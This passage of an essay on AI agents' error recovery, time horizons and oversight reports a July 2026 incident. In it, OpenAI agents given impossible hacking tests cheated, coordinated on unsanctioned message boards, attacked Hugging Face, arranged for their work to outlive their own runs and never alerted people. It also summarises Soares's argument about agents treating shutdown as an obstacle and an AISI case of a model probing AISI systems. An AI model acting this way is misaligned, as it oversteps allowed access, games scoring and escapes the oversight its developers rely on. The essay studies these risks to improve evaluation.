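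The post argues that this has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An agent can write a set of tests and revise its program until it passes, so it can usually recover from its mistakes. The author estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks in March 2026, but thinks the 90% horizon is much shorter. This is one researcher's estimate, based largely on demonstrations and personal trials. It also applies to work in which tests catch many of the errors for the agent.

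*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* replies that any chance of an unrecoverable error, however small, keeps the horizon finite. The same is true in the simple model, where the length is infinite only when *r* is exactly 1. But a finite horizon can still grow faster than exponentially for a while, depending on how *r* approaches 1. If the share of unrepaired errors halves every year, the horizon doubles every year, which is only exponential growth. This halving seems more likely than steady ten-point gains in *r* if the errors that remain are the hardest to repair.

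Another argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to do anything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this assumes what it needs to show, because the trend may not lead to such an AI. The post is more favorable to the idea that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. For example, employers hire people for years after week-long trials, although AIs can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do. The post also mentions the view that a general skill such as long-term planning could suddenly unlock long tasks, which is close to the view that noticing errors and replanning is one general capacity.

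AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends faster growth with a toy model in which an AI starts a task ahead of a person but progresses more slowly. Suppose the AI starts ten points ahead and the person gains five points an hour. If the AI gains three points an hour, the person catches up after five hours. At four points it takes ten hours, at 4.5 it takes 20, and at five the person never catches up. A physicist who commented on the group's blog objected that performance doesn't rise in a straight line, because extra time helps less and less, and eventually not at all. The commenter added that chess programs are far better than people but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles.

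Measured horizons don't yet show whether growth is faster than exponential. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve fitted to METR's measurements. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that growth has risen to tenfold a year, from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's estimate in November 2026 was still about tenfold. A single increase in the growth rate would explain these figures as well as continuous acceleration would.

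Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last or less time. METR reports that in AI Futures Project's model, changing how much easier each doubling gets can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 92% as long as the one before. The horizon would become infinite in under four years. After one year, it would have grown 13-fold, compared with tenfold if every doubling took 3.6 months. That difference would be hard to detect, because METR's margin of error has usually been a factor of two in each direction. After two years the difference would be clear, at more than 500-fold compared with 100-fold.

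## What each answer implies for sudden autonomy and oversight

An agent that repairs its own failures needs less help, so the people in charge of it get fewer chances to see what it is doing. If noticing errors and replanning are one capacity, agents could start needing less help in many kinds of work at once, but tests in one kind would help predict the change in others. If they are several capacities, each unexpected improvement would affect fewer kinds of work, and tests in other kinds would be a poor guide to it. In either case, an agent that can get past a technical fault may also get past a rule, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

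### Does skill on long tasks bring a stubborn goal?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that AI can't succeed at long, difficult tasks without something that looks like wanting. A large engineering project has too many possible surprises for anyone to plan for each in advance. Whoever carries it out has to understand each obstacle as it comes, get past it and return to the same goal. Soares says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside the AI.

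Soares added that the target may not be the one developers intended. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals and friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that had the wrong target and was very good at overcoming obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as "just another obstacle".

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that language models already adjust to obstacles without wanting anything in the sense that matters. A model asked how to achieve something will suggest methods and adapt them when they fail, but it will pursue a different goal if asked to. The usual arguments about danger concern goals that people can't set or test, and skill with obstacles doesn't show that a model has such goals. Christiano did expect more competent models to be more likely to want high reward, or something correlated with reward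 in training, but he saw no special link to long tasks.

This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, mostly sided with Soares but agreed that models would be fairly safe if people could read and choose their goals. Another participant warned that this might stop being true if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning, which developers have since used heavily. The outlook for reading models' goals has also worsened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

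I think Christiano is right that skill at replanning around obstacles doesn't imply a goal of resisting shutdown. A chess program finds ways round its opponent's defences but never resists being switched off. But its moves can't affect the off switch, whereas an agent that works on computers can often reach the systems people use to control it.

Soares's argument fits the single-capacity answer, but the worry about shutdown doesn't depend on that answer. Permissions, logs, monitors and stop commands are mostly software, and agents are strongest at working with software. An agent might therefore be able to get around its overseers even if it were very bad at other work, such as running a restaurant.

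### How much training would it take?

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expected much of the progress from chatbots to agents to come from "unhobbling", or removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has. A small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its errors and make plans. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the gains from unhobbling as discrete additions to steady growth in computing power and efficiency. If one such addition enabled models to correct their errors in every kind of task, autonomy could arrive suddenly.

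Half of this has held up well, since models did have unused ability to correct themselves, which reasoning training or even the word "Wait" could bring out. But no single small amount of training has produced a reliable agent. The desktop agents in ReInBench left nearly half of their errors unrepaired, and METR's time horizons have grown at an increasing rate, without a single leap. The deadline in Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 is still a year away, but progress toward it has taken more training than "a small amount" suggests.

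In 2025, Kokotajlo and the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis agreed that the key ability was staying on track through long tasks of any kind, but disagreed over whether further training would produce a general skill. Kokotajlo thought that models had probably been gaining this ability, and that reinforcement learning in many different environments would teach skills that carry over to new ones. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to replace a very good software engineer at a leading lab.

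Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only to tasks of limited length. A person who learns to reason learns a compact method that works on problems of any length. Reasoning models seemed to have learned no such method. Each could handle problems only up to a certain length, and extending that limit took another, larger round of training. Ruthenis expected agents to follow the same pattern, with each small extension requiring much more training, and to fail badly outside the environments they were trained in.

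Horizons on software tasks have since grown about tenfold in a year, which is hard to call a small extension. This favours Kokotajlo's view of the pace but doesn't settle the cause. Developers could have achieved the growth through far more training on software, as Ruthenis would expect, and agents do worse where no program can check their answers. Ruthenis's view is also compatible with a surprise. If there is a compact method that today's training can't find, progress would stay uneven until somebody developed a kind of training that could.

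A third participant suggested that some long tasks need no general skill because one worker can hand them to another after a short briefing. Agents that can work only for short stretches could then complete a long project in relays.

### Four ways recovery could improve

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and tests how many of its errors it repairs in coding. It is also starting to use agents for purchasing, and wants safeguards in place before they repair 80% of their errors there. These are invented recovery rates for four successive models:

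| | Coding | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity, rising smoothly | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% |
| One capacity, past a threshold | 60%, 61%, 62%, 90% | 50%, 51%, 52%, 80% |
| Several, rising smoothly | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 50%, 53%, 56%, 59% |
| Several, past thresholds | 60%, 61%, 90%, 91% | 50%, 51%, 52%, 80% |

If one capacity rises smoothly, people will first notice agents needing slightly less help with everything. Once the developer has measured both domains in the first two models, it can predict purchasing results fairly well from coding results alone. By the second model, it could predict that the recovery rate in purchasing is likely to reach 80% with the fourth, which gives eight months' notice. To get this warning, the developer has to track the recovery rate directly, because success on long jobs can jump even when recovery improves steadily.

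If noticing errors and replanning is one capacity that passes a threshold, the first three models show almost no sign of the coming jump, and the fourth is suddenly better at both coding and purchasing. People could learn from a coding test that purchasing was affected too, on the same day, but they would have only the time between that test and the model's release to prepare. They would also need safeguards in every domain at once.

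If there are several capacities and each rises smoothly, coding scores are a misleading guide to other domains. Someone who relied on them would expect purchasing agents to reach 80% with the fourth model, when at three points per model they are still 28 months away. Coding scores could also underestimate agents, if they improve fastest in a domain that nobody tests. Testing purchasing directly would give ample notice before agents reach 80% there.

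Warning is least useful if there are several capacities with separate thresholds. Coding performance jumps with the third model while purchasing barely improves, which might convince people that purchasing is safe. Purchasing then jumps with the fourth model, when coding gains only a point. Each jump affects one domain, and the first at least shows that jumps can happen. But a job that needs both skills becomes practical only with the fourth model, and that change will look as sudden to anyone watching the job as a jump in a single capacity.

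### Fewer reasons to stop and ask

A failed step is a natural checkpoint. An agent that can't get past it has to ask for help, and whoever answers may look at what else the agent has been doing. How quickly these checkpoints disappear depends on which component improves. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a long job, repairs some of those it notices and asks a person about the rest:

| Share noticed | Share of those repaired | Errors repaired | Requests for help | Errors unnoticed |
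|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 40% | 36 | 54 | 10 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 90% | 81 | 9 | 10 |

If noticing improves first, the agent asks for help more often, and people see more of its work. If repair improves first, requests for help fall from 30 to five while 50 errors still go unnoticed. That agent seems more independent than the one in the last row, which asks nine times but leaves only ten errors unnoticed. Overseers therefore can't treat few requests for help as a sign of reliability. If a single capacity governs both noticing and repair, the dangerous combination of good repair and poor noticing is less likely.

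People can replace the lost checkpoints with scheduled ones, such as a review after every 200 actions. Scheduled reviews are more demanding, because the reviewer has to look for problems in work that seems to be going well, instead of answering a question about a known problem. They also slow down an agent whose main advantage is that it can work without waiting for people.

### Technical faults and rules

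Monitoring has to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody has approved (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). Better self-repair reduces mistakes, but it could make the other two more common.

Suppose the agent moving customer records can't delete the old database. If a stuck process is blocking the deletion, the agent should find another way. If the company allows only a manager to delete customer records, it should stop and ask. Both obstacles can appear to the agent as a refused command, and much the same skill in diagnosing the refusal and looking for another route would get it past either one.

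The ability to work around faults probably does bring the ability to work around rules, at least within the same domain. Whether the agent uses it depends on whether it recognises that the obstacle is a rule and whether it gives the rule more weight than finishing the job. Being good at repairs doesn't ensure either. Training can even make the agent give rules less weight if a scoring program rewards every finished job and doesn't detect when the agent broke a rule to finish it.

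### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents faced both kinds of obstacle in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many that had impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

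METR staff and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

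The agents were persistent, but much of their effort was unnecessary. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They then spent days trying to make those answers look legitimate, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI wasn't running that check. The belief was reasonable, because they had found the check in the published description of the test. They also couldn't see the result of submitting an answer, because submitting ended the run. Their work shows that an agent can be very good at replanning without having found out whether its original plan would fail.

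Wijk and colleagues also judge that, by working together, the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agent that started the main board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and far more budget left. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. A time horizon measured on single agents can therefore understate what a group can do.

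Agents often accepted the end of their own run but made sure the work would continue without them, so stopping one agent would not have stopped the project. This differs from the resistance to shutdown that Soares described.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. The attack fits badly with Christiano's point that people can set a model's goal by asking for it, since the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw. It fits much better with his expectation that capable models would come to want something close to reward, and with Soares's claim that the target may differ from the one people asked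 for.

A few agents did hold back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to some data, but asked the board for permission first and dropped the idea when a third agent objected on ethical grounds. So agents equally able to get past obstacles can differ in what they are willing to do, which suggests that ability and willingness are partly separate.

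That request for permission also shows that the job of checking the agents' actions had passed from people to the agents themselves. Agents set up rules for holding and vetoing each other's actions, though one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening.

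The attack grew within hours, but OpenAI had some warning, because the behaviour behind it had been visible for about two months. By its own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On July 4 their traffic caused an outage, and on July 6 OpenAI erased the board they were using. New agents were communicating again within a day of the experiments restarting. They had no memory of the first board, so the tendency must have come from the models and the situation, and erasing the messages left both in place.

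The investigation can't show how common such behaviour is, because it covered only agents that used the board, on dates that OpenAI chose. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. An internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, but the investigators couldn't run it. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Their remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know whether the same training produced both the persistence and the disregard for rules.

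AISI describes another impossible task, a security test that it had set up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off an alert. Repairing a fault and breaking a rule may be hardest for an agent to tell apart when a task has no permitted solution, because every approach that might work is then forbidden.

### What evaluators should do

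If noticing errors and replanning are one general capacity, evaluators can learn a lot from testing a few domains. They should measure recovery from errors often and precisely in coding, where tests are easy to run, and confirm the result in one or two very different kinds of work. A jump in recovery in coding should delay wider access in every domain until people have checked the safeguards there.

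If there are several capacities, an agent's coding results are weak evidence of how well it will notice and fix errors in other work. Evaluators should test each kind of work before agents do it unsupervised, and test noticing and repair separately to identify agents that rarely ask for help and miss half their errors. They can't test everything, so they should start with the skills that bear on oversight, such as handling permissions, logs and security. They should also test jobs that combine domains, because an agent can suddenly become able to do these when its last weak skill improves.

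The pace at which error recovery improves affects when to test. If it improves smoothly, testing each new model and following the trend is enough. If it can jump suddenly at some threshold, evaluators should also test unfinished versions during training, and developers should wait between the final tests and release, since that may be the only time anyone has to prepare. Nobody knows in advance which pattern will hold, and testing during training is a much smaller burden than dealing with an unexpected jump.

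Whichever answer is right, evaluators should score how agents handle faults separately from how they handle rules. They could give an agent the same purchase twice, once with the supplier's website down and once with a price above its spending limit. The agent should find another supplier in the first case and ask for approval in the second. Suppose two agents both get past 90% of the faults, but one evades 5% of the limits and the other 80%. A test that rewards getting past any obstacle would score them at 47.5% and 85%, ranking the worse-behaved agent higher. Running such pairs on many models would also show whether models that get better at handling faults also evade more rules.

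Evaluators should make some of the tasks impossible on purpose, run them in a sealed environment, and give credit to agents that stop and report that the task is impossible. They should remove any that are impossible by accident. They also need far more runs than usual, and some runs should let agents meet. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs. Behaviour that rare can still matter, because one agent started the main message board in July and more than 50 agents were using it within hours.

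Tighter security would help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say it won't prevent similar incidents by itself as agents become more capable. METR wants developers to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. For the July incident, they could run the same paired tests of faults and rules on versions of the model from before and after the training that made it so persistent. If both scores rose together, developers would have reason to fear that the next gain in persistence will bring more rule-breaking.
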